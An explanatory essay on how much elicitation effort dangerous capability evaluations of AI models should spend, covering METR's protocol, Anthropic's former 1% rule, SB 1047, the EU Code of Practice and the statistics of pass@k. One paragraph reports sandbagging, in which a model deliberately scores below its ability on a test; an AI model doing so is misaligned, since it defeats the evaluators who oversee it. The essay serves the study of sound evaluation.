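# Fixed elicitation effort budgets for dangerous capability evaluations

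## What an elicitation budget is and why evaluators fix one

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm or help a person do it. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing groups run these evaluations on new models, often before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists what they look for: knowledge useful in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and skill at manipulation, deception, AI research and acting without supervision. A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers work to get a good performance out of it. An elicitation budget sets how much computing power, training data, expert time and repeated improvement the testers may or must put into each model.

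Evaluators cannot test a dangerous model on a real power grid, so they use substitute tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators identify a way a future system could cause harm and work out which lesser abilities would appear before the dangerous one. They design "proxy tasks" that require those lesser abilities, then try to get the model to complete them. If it ever succeeds, the developer should halt development or deployment until it has adequate precautions in place. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the exercise as a comparison with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. An elicitation budget sets how hard evaluators should try before they report that a model falls short of the threshold.

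### Elicitation and the meaning of a failed test

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Much of this needs a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Testers can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples from the test's domain.

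Without elicitation, a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, calls these failures "spurious" in its 2024 elicitation guidelines. For example, the model might refuse on ethical grounds, a bug in the scaffold might cut off part of the instructions, or the model might submit its answer without checking it despite having plenty of its allowance left. A bug fix or a little fine-tuning would correct any of these failures, and an attacker could do the same. Evaluators have under-elicited a model if they stop before it shows an ability that a relevant actor could bring out. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they measured and the score that more or better elicitation would reach.

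The gap can be large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

A model's score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, because completing a task proves that the model can do it, while failing shows only that it fails under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations of observed behaviour cannot set an upper bound at all, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. The Singapore agenda is slightly milder, but also concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

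A failed test can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on the elicitation procedure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a result always reflects the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as the model. Suppose a procedure brings out the ability in 90% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. A failure is then ten times as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it, which is decent evidence that the ability is absent. If the procedure works on only 10% of capable models, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and a failure is almost no evidence. To find out how well their procedure works, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model that they know has the ability, on which they can check that the procedure finds it.

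Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, makes this harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed such underperformance in experiments. If the reference model tries its best and the model under test does not, the positive control overstates what the procedure would catch.

### What a budget counts

Computing power is the easiest component for evaluators to report, and it has two parts. Run-time compute is what the model uses while attempting a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word. Adaptation compute is what evaluators use beforehand to improve the model or its scaffold, for instance through fine-tuning or trial runs on practice tasks. A budget that limits only tokens per attempt does not limit adaptation compute.

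Even run-time compute has no single agreed measure. Some evaluators limit tokens, others limit "turns" (the number of steps the model may take), clock time or money. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had to convert such limits before they could compare published tests. A limit of 250 turns on one software engineering benchmark came to as much as 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on another came to as much as 7.3 million. They derived these figures from their own test runs, so a wordier model or a different scaffold would give different ones. Nor do equal totals mean equal opportunity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same token allowance. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any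 attempt succeeded. (This way of scoring is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.)

The number of worked examples or human ratings is an imperfect measure of fine-tuning effort, because a thousand examples from a specialist may do more than a hundred thousand scraped from the web. Fine-tuning may also either surface an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats this distinction as unsettled enough to need a formal theory. Past some point, more data teaches new abilities instead of eliciting existing ones. Where that point lies matters less if the attacker could collect the same data.

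Evaluators measure expert effort in hours, or more often in calendar time. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, tests with hand-made elicitation take one to two weeks, and full expert probing takes several weeks. Neither hours nor weeks account for the skill of the people doing the work. An experienced penetration tester who spends forty hours on a scaffold may find an important change that a new graduate might miss in the same time.

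The last component is the number of rounds of improvement. In each round, the testers run the model on practice tasks, read the transcripts, find the most common causes of failure, fix what they can and run the model again. A round may take anywhere from an afternoon to a month. The testers keep the practice tasks separate from the final test because tuning the scaffold to the test questions would inflate the score.

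These quantities do not convert neatly into one another, as an older METR experiment shows. To improve an agent built on GPT-4, METR (2024) had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. This one improvement used human labour, data, adaptation compute and run-time compute, and there is no fixed rate for converting the ratings into an equivalent number of extra tokens. In the same study, METR records its effort on another version of the agent as "a day or two".

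As a common unit, money works for accounting but is a poor measure of effort, since one dollar can buy very different amounts of performance. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks across different agent set-ups. Another candidate is "compute-equivalent gain", which Eli and Joel describe in *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the improvement from an enhancement. Using this measure, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some enhancements were equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. But the gain is known only after the work is done, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide in advance how much to spend.

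### Caps, floors and matched budgets

An elicitation budget can set a cap, which is the most that evaluators may spend, or a floor, which is the least they must spend. A matched budget is the same amount for every model in a comparison. One budget can be more than one of these. For example, a limit of ten million tokens for each of five models is both a cap and a matched budget, but it sets no minimum for the hours spent on the scaffold.

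In its example protocol for testing autonomous models, METR (2024) sets a minimum budget for each task, asking that the compute allowed cost at least twice as much as the human labour the task would need. For a job that takes an engineer eight hours at $100 an hour, that means at least $1,600 of compute. METR also meant the whole evaluation to be feasible for a small team in around a month, on a few million dollars, which works more like a cap on the project. McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets for tracking progress from one model to the next, provided evaluators test every model over a large shared range of compute. They warn that making results comparable does not guarantee full elicitation.

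Instead of fixing an amount, evaluators can continue until results stop improving. METR's guidelines come close to this for rounds of work, which testers repeat until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major kind of failure, or until they have fixed the five most important causes and new ones have appeared. For run-time compute, AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes work on "minimum informative budgets", which would depend on checking that extra compute no longer lets models solve harder tasks.

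This kind of rule is better than any preset number for finding a model's limits, but it has weaknesses. Scores may level off because of a time limit or a poor scaffold while the model is still far from its limits. Spending is also open-ended. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the tokens raised success by roughly the same absolute amount, so there was no obvious place to stop. Someone also has to judge when improvement has ended, and that person has a conflict of interest if they want to release the model.

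### The case for fixing effort

Evaluators most often argue for a fixed budget on the grounds that it makes models easier to compare. If one model gets a month of careful scaffolding and another gets an afternoon, the difference in their scores partly reflects the testers' effort. METR acknowledges that its staff put most of their work into agents based on GPT-4 and largely carried the same techniques over to the older GPT-3.5, so its study may have overstated the gap between the two. AISI's early account leaves open how much bespoke effort each model should get and how that affects comparisons. A matched budget removes one source of unfairness, but a scaffold built around one model's behavior may still suit another badly, regardless of the hours spent.

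Reproducibility is a humbler benefit and, to my mind, hard to dispute.

As *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is about a testing configuration rather than the model. If evaluators write down the elicitation budget beforehand, a second team can use the same one.

Fixed effort also makes costs predictable, which matters now that evaluations can be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public leaderboard of AI agents at about $40,000, for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. An institute that expects several new models in the same month needs to know roughly how much each will cost to test.

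A developer that tests its own model and would prefer to find it safe can prompt lazily, reuse last year's scaffold and truthfully report a low score. METR wants protocols that evaluators can specify ahead of time and outsiders can audit, partly because developers may face intense pressure to get the result they want. Only a minimum budget helps with this problem, since a maximum gives such a developer a respectable reason to stop. A minimum number of tokens is also easier to audit than a minimum amount of expert time, because forty hours of half-hearted prompting satisfy a forty-hour requirement.

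### The attacker's budget

The main objection to fixing a budget is that it doesn't bind threat actors, the people or groups whose skill, money and time an evaluation is meant to represent. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse evaluation can reassure people only if the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of a model without safety training, but these shrink or vanish if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or someone steals them. Attackers can also keep working after the evaluators report their results, which is why METR proposes adding a safety margin to the measured score.

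AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for a model that can complete the attack with a larger budget.

A low cap can be defensible if it matches what a particular actor could afford, since, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, results at small budgets are informative about misuse by people with few resources. But run-time compute is cheap, so this justifies fewer low caps than one might expect. In AISI's cyber tests of March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations are expensive because evaluators run many tasks many times, which an attacker with a single target does not have to do.

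## What policies, protocols and laws say about how much effort to spend

No common standard sets how much elicitation a dangerous capability evaluation needs. A few documents give figures for parts of this work, and most of the figures date from 2023 and 2024. METR's protocol has a money budget and a stopping rule. Anthropic's first safety policy had a percentage of training cost, which the company has since dropped, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed had a limit on fine-tuning compute. Newer policies mostly describe an attacker whom evaluators should match, but don't specify how much effort that takes.

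### METR's protocol of 2024

METR based its budget of about a month and a few million dollars (under $2 million elsewhere in the same document) on what developers could bear, not on what an attacker could spend. A month seemed to METR a reasonable time to pause a release or a training run. A company running ten evaluations a year would spend $20 million, and much more than that might strain the smallest of the leading developers.

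METR argued that if a developer's own team cannot get much more out of a model in a month of work, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. METR also noted that the team might miss a simple trick by bad luck, or that general progress in building agents might make work that is laborious now easy next year. Spending more hours would reduce the risk of missing a trick but do little about later progress.

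METR's minimum compute spend for each task, twice the cost of the human labour, becomes expensive for long tasks. The longest would take a person up to 256 hours. If labour costs $100 an hour, even a 128-hour task would require $25,600 of compute per attempt. Evaluators could spend less than this minimum on the harder tasks if the model was obviously unlikely to succeed. The exception saves a good deal of money, but it relies on the evaluators' opinion of the model, which the test is meant to replace.

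METR set the floor at twice the cost of human labour because that already covers most scenarios in which agents have to compete economically with people, and because agents in 2024 seldom made good use of much larger budgets. It conceded that a model could still be dangerous at twenty times the cost of labour. The second reason is now much weaker, since AISI later found that success on cyber tasks rose with each doubling of tokens. The comparison with wages also doesn't suit an attacker who needs to succeed only once, so for tasks like building a bioweapon METR suggested about ten times the budget, which the agent could divide among several attempts.

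The protocol also has a stopping rule for repeated runs. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that the score lies below a threshold, evaluators rerun the tasks until the confidence interval falls below it, with a correction for having chosen when to stop. If it doesn't, they treat the model as above the threshold. This rule accounts for random variation between runs but not for poor elicitation, because a model with a broken scaffold can fail consistently.

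### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

In its companion guidelines, METR decides when elicitation is finished by sorting failures according to how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a truncated prompt, has an easy fix that works on almost any task. A real failure, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggling to use something the model read earlier, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand that could cause trouble on other tasks. For example, if an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step so carefully, an instruction to hurry would help but might produce careless mistakes elsewhere.

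METR has evaluators handle each kind differently in the final test. They must deal with every spurious failure by fixing it and rerunning the task, patching the run and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success. The last option is allowed because the aim is to estimate what the model could do once the bug was fixed, without evaluators having to fix every bug themselves. Real failures in the final test count as failures, provided the evaluators made a good-faith attempt to fix them on the practice tasks. Evaluators may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

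METR's stopping rule also depends on this sorting, since evaluators may stop after addressing the top five causes of failure only if no spurious ones remain. The rule sets a minimum amount of work but doesn't specify it in hours or dollars. Five is an arbitrary number, but it makes some sense because the rule also requires new failures to appear, which shows that the evaluators have at least removed the obstacles that were hiding them.

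An evaluator who labels a bad habit a real limitation rather than a spurious failure has less to fix and will report a lower score. METR tried to limit this discretion. It labels a failure of disposition, such as giving up early, spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that each failed run has an explanation and a permitted reason for letting it stand.

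METR also worried about developers who do the elicitation badly. Most models would do poorly on its tasks by default, because their makers train them as chat assistants and not as agents that work alone for hours. A developer that wants a low score could therefore get one through weak elicitation, without cheating on any particular question. METR suggested that outsiders could do all the elicitation or check the developer's report. Failing that, the developer could declare publicly that it had tried its best, in the hope that whistleblowers would speak up if it had not. These options differ greatly in cost and in how much the result should be trusted.

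When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with this method, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups, or that further work affects them as the guidelines assume.

### The safety margin

Evaluators would apply METR's safety margin by raising the measured score to allow for further training and some number of months of additional elicitation, then comparing the result with the threshold.

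METR designed its score partly so that evaluators could add a margin to it. The score is a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model's errors on easier tasks balance its successes on harder ones. Tasks at each difficulty level take four times as long as those at the level below. If evaluators measured a horizon of two hours and chose a margin of one level, they would treat the model as having a horizon of eight hours.

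METR did not prescribe a size for the margin, but pointed to its own experiment on post-training gains for rough estimates. The right size depends on the decision being made. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must allow for all the fine-tuning others might do, while one that keeps the weights on its own servers mainly has to consider theft and clever prompting. METR did give one concrete bound, which it called very conservative: a model with a measured horizon under one hour seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The bound is of little use for leading models, whose horizons are now well over an hour.

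Evaluators would also have to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believed their margin was large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the result. This could show that the margin was too small, but probably only after the developer had acted on the result.

### Anthropic's 1% rule

Anthropic (2023) tied elicitation effort to the cost of training in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to strengthen safeguards as models become more dangerous. A model belonged at the third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. It qualified if it met either criterion immediately, or after post-training work "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". That work included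 fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time.

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the 1% threshold is $1 million. The 1% was part of the definition of a dangerous model, not a spending requirement. But a developer that wants to show that its model falls below ASL-3 has to spend about that much trying to elicit dangerous abilities, so the definition implies a minimum effort. It also implies a maximum, since an ability that took 2% of the training cost to elicit would not have counted.

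Anthropic had in mind an attacker who steals a model and fine-tunes it. Its staff thought this attacker could almost certainly remove the model's safety training for less than 1% of the training cost. A model could therefore reach ASL-3 on its underlying abilities even if the public version refused every harmful request.

A budget set as a percentage of training cost depends on what the developer spends, regardless of what an attacker could spend. If a developer learned to train an equally capable model for a tenth of the price, the rule would let it spend a tenth as much on elicitation, while an attacker would have as much money as before. The rule would also give models different budgets unless they cost the same to train.

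The policy also included a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the level it was worried about, and to repeat them at every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test would then still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level at the next.

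That calculation assumes that the tests measure ability correctly. Missing one of the enhancements that Epoch AI equated with five times the training compute would use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer before any further training, and missing one equated with twenty times would exceed it. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It promised to stop offering a model to new customers if it found that it had under-elicited the model and that the model could pass the dangerous capability tests.

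The same policy also set a minimum amount of expert time for a different kind of test. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to get dangerous help from it with its safeguards switched on. The test therefore measured the strength of the safeguards as well as the model's underlying capability.

### What replaced the 1% rule

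These numbers stayed in the policy for thirteen months. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, which keeps the best of several answers. In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because their methods could not predict buffers with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. However, the rule about 1% of training cost had not ensured that evaluators used the two omitted techniques, though both are cheap to run.

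The review also reports that Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the percentage with a description of the attacker. Researchers had to show that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They would test versions without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The wording requires only enough effort to estimate how far an attacker would get. That takes fewer resources than matching the attacker's effort, but it relies on a forecast that Anthropic called very difficult.

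Anthropic kept some minimum requirements. It still promised basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. It aimed to finish the assessment and reach a decision within about a month, and it had to consider any technique available to a "moderately resourced group", meaning one that had no confidential information and did not build large amounts of custom infrastructure. It dropped the figure of dozens of expert hours and explicitly declined to specify a number.

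Anthropic gives two reasons for dropping the figures in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and the science of evaluation is too immature to say precisely how large a buffer should be. (The changelog describes the old rule as using 1% of compute for elicitation, but the original said 1% of total training cost.) Both reasons are sound, but they support revising the figures regularly as much as abolishing them.

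Two revisions to Anthropic's policy in 2025 changed its capability thresholds and security rules. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and four smaller updates brought it to version 3.4 in July. That version contains no elicitation budget. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish reports every three to six months with its evaluations and reasoning. Outside reviewers must assess the reasoning in some cases, mainly when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has withheld significant information from the public version.

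Anthropic's policy gives a rough budget for one attacker. Its threshold for the development of novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. An evaluator could use this as a guide to how much effort to spend, but the policy does not specify a number of tokens or hours.

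### California's fine-tuning threshold

California nearly set a legal threshold for fine-tuning compute in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. A copy with less fine-tuning would have remained a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duty to take reasonable care would have extended to it.

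The threshold divided responsibility between companies and did not require evaluators to spend anything. Still, a developer that is responsible for what others make of its model, up to a certain amount of fine-tuning, has a good reason to find out what that much fine-tuning can do. For the smallest covered model, the amount was 30% of the original training compute, or 10% of the cost. Anthropic's rule had set its limit at 1%. The two figures served different purposes, but the gap between them suggests little agreement about how much modification a developer should anticipate.

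Another limitation of SB 1047's threshold was that it counted only fine-tuning compute. The bill treated a model combined with other software as a derivative regardless of what the software cost to build, so months of skilled work on a scaffold would not have moved a model closer to the threshold.

### Matching the attacker

OpenAI, like Anthropic, bases its standard of effort on what an adversary could do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, but it sets no budget for this work. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They may also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

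Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the way customers will use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools.

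Together, these requirements set a minimum. The Code defines "state of the art" as research and technology that go beyond best practice, and best practice as what developers accept among themselves. A company therefore cannot meet the standard just by doing what its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' reported practices with this provision.

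The Code comes closest to setting a number in its guidance on time. It says evaluators need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and that "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure is an example rather than a fixed requirement, but it is a minimum, and four working weeks is close to METR's month. On compute, the Code requires an "adequate" budget, enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. Developers must also pay for engineers to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, which make up much of what METR calls spurious failure.

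The Code pays more attention to evaluators' expertise than most of these documents do. It lists three signs that an evaluator is qualified: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used or peer-reviewed evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Such requirements don't guarantee good elicitation, but they make a commitment to spend twenty days on it firmer, because a specialist has to do the work.

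The Code's security rules describe an attacker as about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with substantial attack infrastructure already in place. This definition helps set how well a developer must guard a model against theft, and is not an elicitation budget. For elicitation, Appendix 3 asks signatories to match the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, who may have more or fewer resources than this attacker.

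Ten people working for three months put in about 600 working days, while five evaluators working for 20 business days put in 100. If the security attacker were also the relevant misuse actor, the evaluators would have to be much more efficient, or leave a wide margin, to claim that they had matched the ten-person group. The evaluators do have better access, since the Code entitles them to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

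A developer need not appoint outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The benchmark condition lets a low-effort comparison help decide whether a model gets a labor-intensive outside evaluation, but lightweight benchmarks may not reveal that a new model responds unusually well to elicitation.

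When outside evaluators take part, the same provisions require developers to give them adequate time, access and other resources, including compute. Industry resisted this while the Code was in draft. One respondent objected that guaranteed time, engineering support, compute budgets and unrestricted access went far beyond current norms, under which developers admit selected assessors on strict security and confidentiality terms, and asked the drafters to recognise a variety of approaches instead. The security concern is reasonable, and the final text directs developers to protect the model when they grant deeper access. But the final Code still obliges developers to supply adequate resources. An evaluator who depends on the developer for compute cannot promise any particular level of effort unless the developer promises to supply that compute.

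An attacker-based standard has the right focus, because the harm depends on what an attacker can do, but it is much harder to check than a numerical one. Two honest teams can disagree about how skilled a terrorist group is, and a developer that chooses to assume attackers are unskilled can meet the standard with little work. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety left the right amount of elicitation effort as an open question.

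### Guidance from government institutes

Governments have agreed on a good deal about how to run evaluations, but not on how much effort to budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It covers automatically graded tests. For tests of agents, which need many more decisions about tools and scaffolds, the Network refers readers to other work, including METR's 2024 protocol.

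The guide says that evaluators who compare models should always score the answers in the same way, but that whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. If they want to know the best a model can do, they should adapt the prompt to the model, because they learn little from a prompt that suits it badly. Identical prompts often conflict with this advice, but a matched budget is compatible with it because two teams can spend the same number of hours finding different prompts.

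As a starting point, the Network suggests that evaluators examine two to five test questions by hand, use 70–80% of the questions to tune their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This split helps prevent evaluators from tuning a model to the questions used to score it, but it doesn't determine how long they should tune. The Network also asks evaluators to balance thoroughness against cost. Its guide doesn't settle whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice or what a team with little money should do first.

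American guidance was still in draft for much of 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sought comments until 31 March on NIST AI 800-2, which sets out practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls these practices preliminary and voluntary. The Network's July guide builds on them and still links to the initial draft. From August to 6 October, NIST (2026) also sought comments on an evaluation framework, AI 200-2.

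AISI's work on "minimum informative budgets" for run-time compute is the most likely source of a government-set minimum for elicitation effort. That minimum would cover only tokens, so evaluators would still have to decide how many days to spend on the scaffold.

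## What equal budgets can and cannot establish in theory

If governments agreed on a fixed elicitation budget and every evaluator used exactly that much effort on every model, the results would be easier to repeat. It is harder to say whether they would be fair, because people use "fair" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of a fair budget

- Equal inputs: evaluators use a matched budget of tokens, expert hours and fine-tuning data.
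- Equal next gain: evaluators divide their effort so that one more unit would raise every model's score by the same amount.
- Equal distance from the ceiling: evaluators stop when every model is equally close to the best score that any amount of effort could bring out.
- Equal threat actor: every model gets the effort that the same attacker could put into it.

An invented example shows how equal budgets of different sizes can lead to different conclusions. At 1 million tokens, model A scores 10% on a set of hacking tasks and model B scores 20%. With every tenfold increase in tokens, A gains 12 percentage points and B gains 4. B leads until about 18 million tokens, where both score 25%, and A leads after that. If the danger threshold is 30%, neither model crosses it at 10 million tokens, where A scores 22% and B 24%. At 100 million tokens, only A crosses it, with 34% to B's 28%.

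The table applies each meaning of fairness to the same two models.

| Rule | Tokens for A | A's score | Tokens for B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inputs | 10 million | 22% | 10 million | 24% |
| Equal next gain | 15 million | 24% | 5 million | 23% |
| Equal distance from the ceiling | 464 million | 42% | 10 million | 24% |
| Equal threat actor | 50 million | 30% | 50 million | 27% |

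The first two rules both use 20 million tokens in total but rank the models in opposite orders. The second gives A 15 million tokens and B 5 million, because at that split another million would add about a third of a point to either score. This rule depends on measuring gains per million tokens. Per doubling of tokens, A always gains 3.6 points and B always gains 1.2, so no split would make their gains equal.

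The scores in the example never level off, so the third rule needs an extra assumption. For the table, we assume that A would stop improving at 46% and B at 28%, and that evaluators stop four percentage points below each maximum. In practice, evaluators don't know the maximum, so they can't tell how far below it they are.

Under the fourth rule, the attacker in the table has 50 million tokens, which cost about $10 per attempt in AISI's cyber tests. With that budget, A just crosses the threshold. The inputs are equal here but need not be. If A's weights were public and B were available only through a monitored service, the same attacker could fine-tune A but not B, so a fair test would have to include fine-tuning for A only.

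Only the fourth meaning is directly about danger. Equal inputs are much easier to specify and check, which is probably why budgets so often take that form. Real models differ in how much they gain from extra tokens, so the conflict between the two also arises in practice.

### The best of many attempts

Much elicitation consists of trying things and keeping what works best. Suppose each try gets a score between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and let F(v) be the probability that a single try scores v or less. All n tries score v or less with probability F(v)^n, so the best one beats v with probability 1 − F(v)^n. Adding this up over every possible v gives the expected best score:

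E[best of n] = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(v)^n) dv

The formula shows one way the curves can cross. Suppose one model always scores 0.6 and another's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The second model's expected best score over n tries is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one try, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. The first model therefore leads with one try and trails with two or more.

Each extra try adds less than the one before, whatever the shape of F. But small gains don't prove the search is finished. If one scaffold idea in a hundred would make the model succeed, a random sample of 50 ideas will include none that work about 60% of the time, and the best score may not move during the search. Evaluators would need to try about 300 ideas for a 95% chance of finding one that works.

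In practice, elicitation attempts are not independent. Testers who read transcripts and fix what went wrong should do better than random search, while ten prompts from the same person may be so similar that they are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

For a task that a model either passes or fails, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. This is pass@k. Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran n attempts at each task, counted the c successes and used

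pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Evaluators then average the result over the tasks.

Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the simpler formula usually gives a lower estimate than the correct estimator, and never a higher one. With one success in ten attempts, it gives 41% for pass@5, while the correct estimator gives 50%. Underestimating is the wrong way to err in a safety test because it can make a model seem less dangerous than it is.

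Chen and colleagues also found that the best set-up depends on the number of attempts. For one of their models, the best temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. An evaluator who tunes a model for one attempt and then runs it a hundred times will get less out of it than an attacker who tunes it for a hundred.

Using pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a success. In "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", one model solved 77.5% of programming problems when automatic tests selected from 100 answers, but 44.5% when the answer was selected by the model's own confidence. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, but someone with a hundred candidate recipes for a pathogen may not be able to check them.

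If every attempt fails, the estimator gives zero for every k up to n, which can be too reassuring. At 95% confidence, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%. An attacker with that rate who made 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Tuning budgets in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have argued about fair budgets for years. Training methods have settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each learning step, and researchers who try more settings usually find better ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of one kind of image generator, trying 100 random settings for each on four sets of images. Most versions could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and a "bad" version with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They concluded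 that researchers should compare the range of best scores a fixed budget is likely to produce, instead of reporting the single best score.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried. In one of their sentiment classification tests, a simple statistical method beat a neural network when each got fewer than 10 trials and lost to it at larger budgets. In another test, one approach was best with under two hours of computing, a second between about six hours and a day, and a third at ten days.

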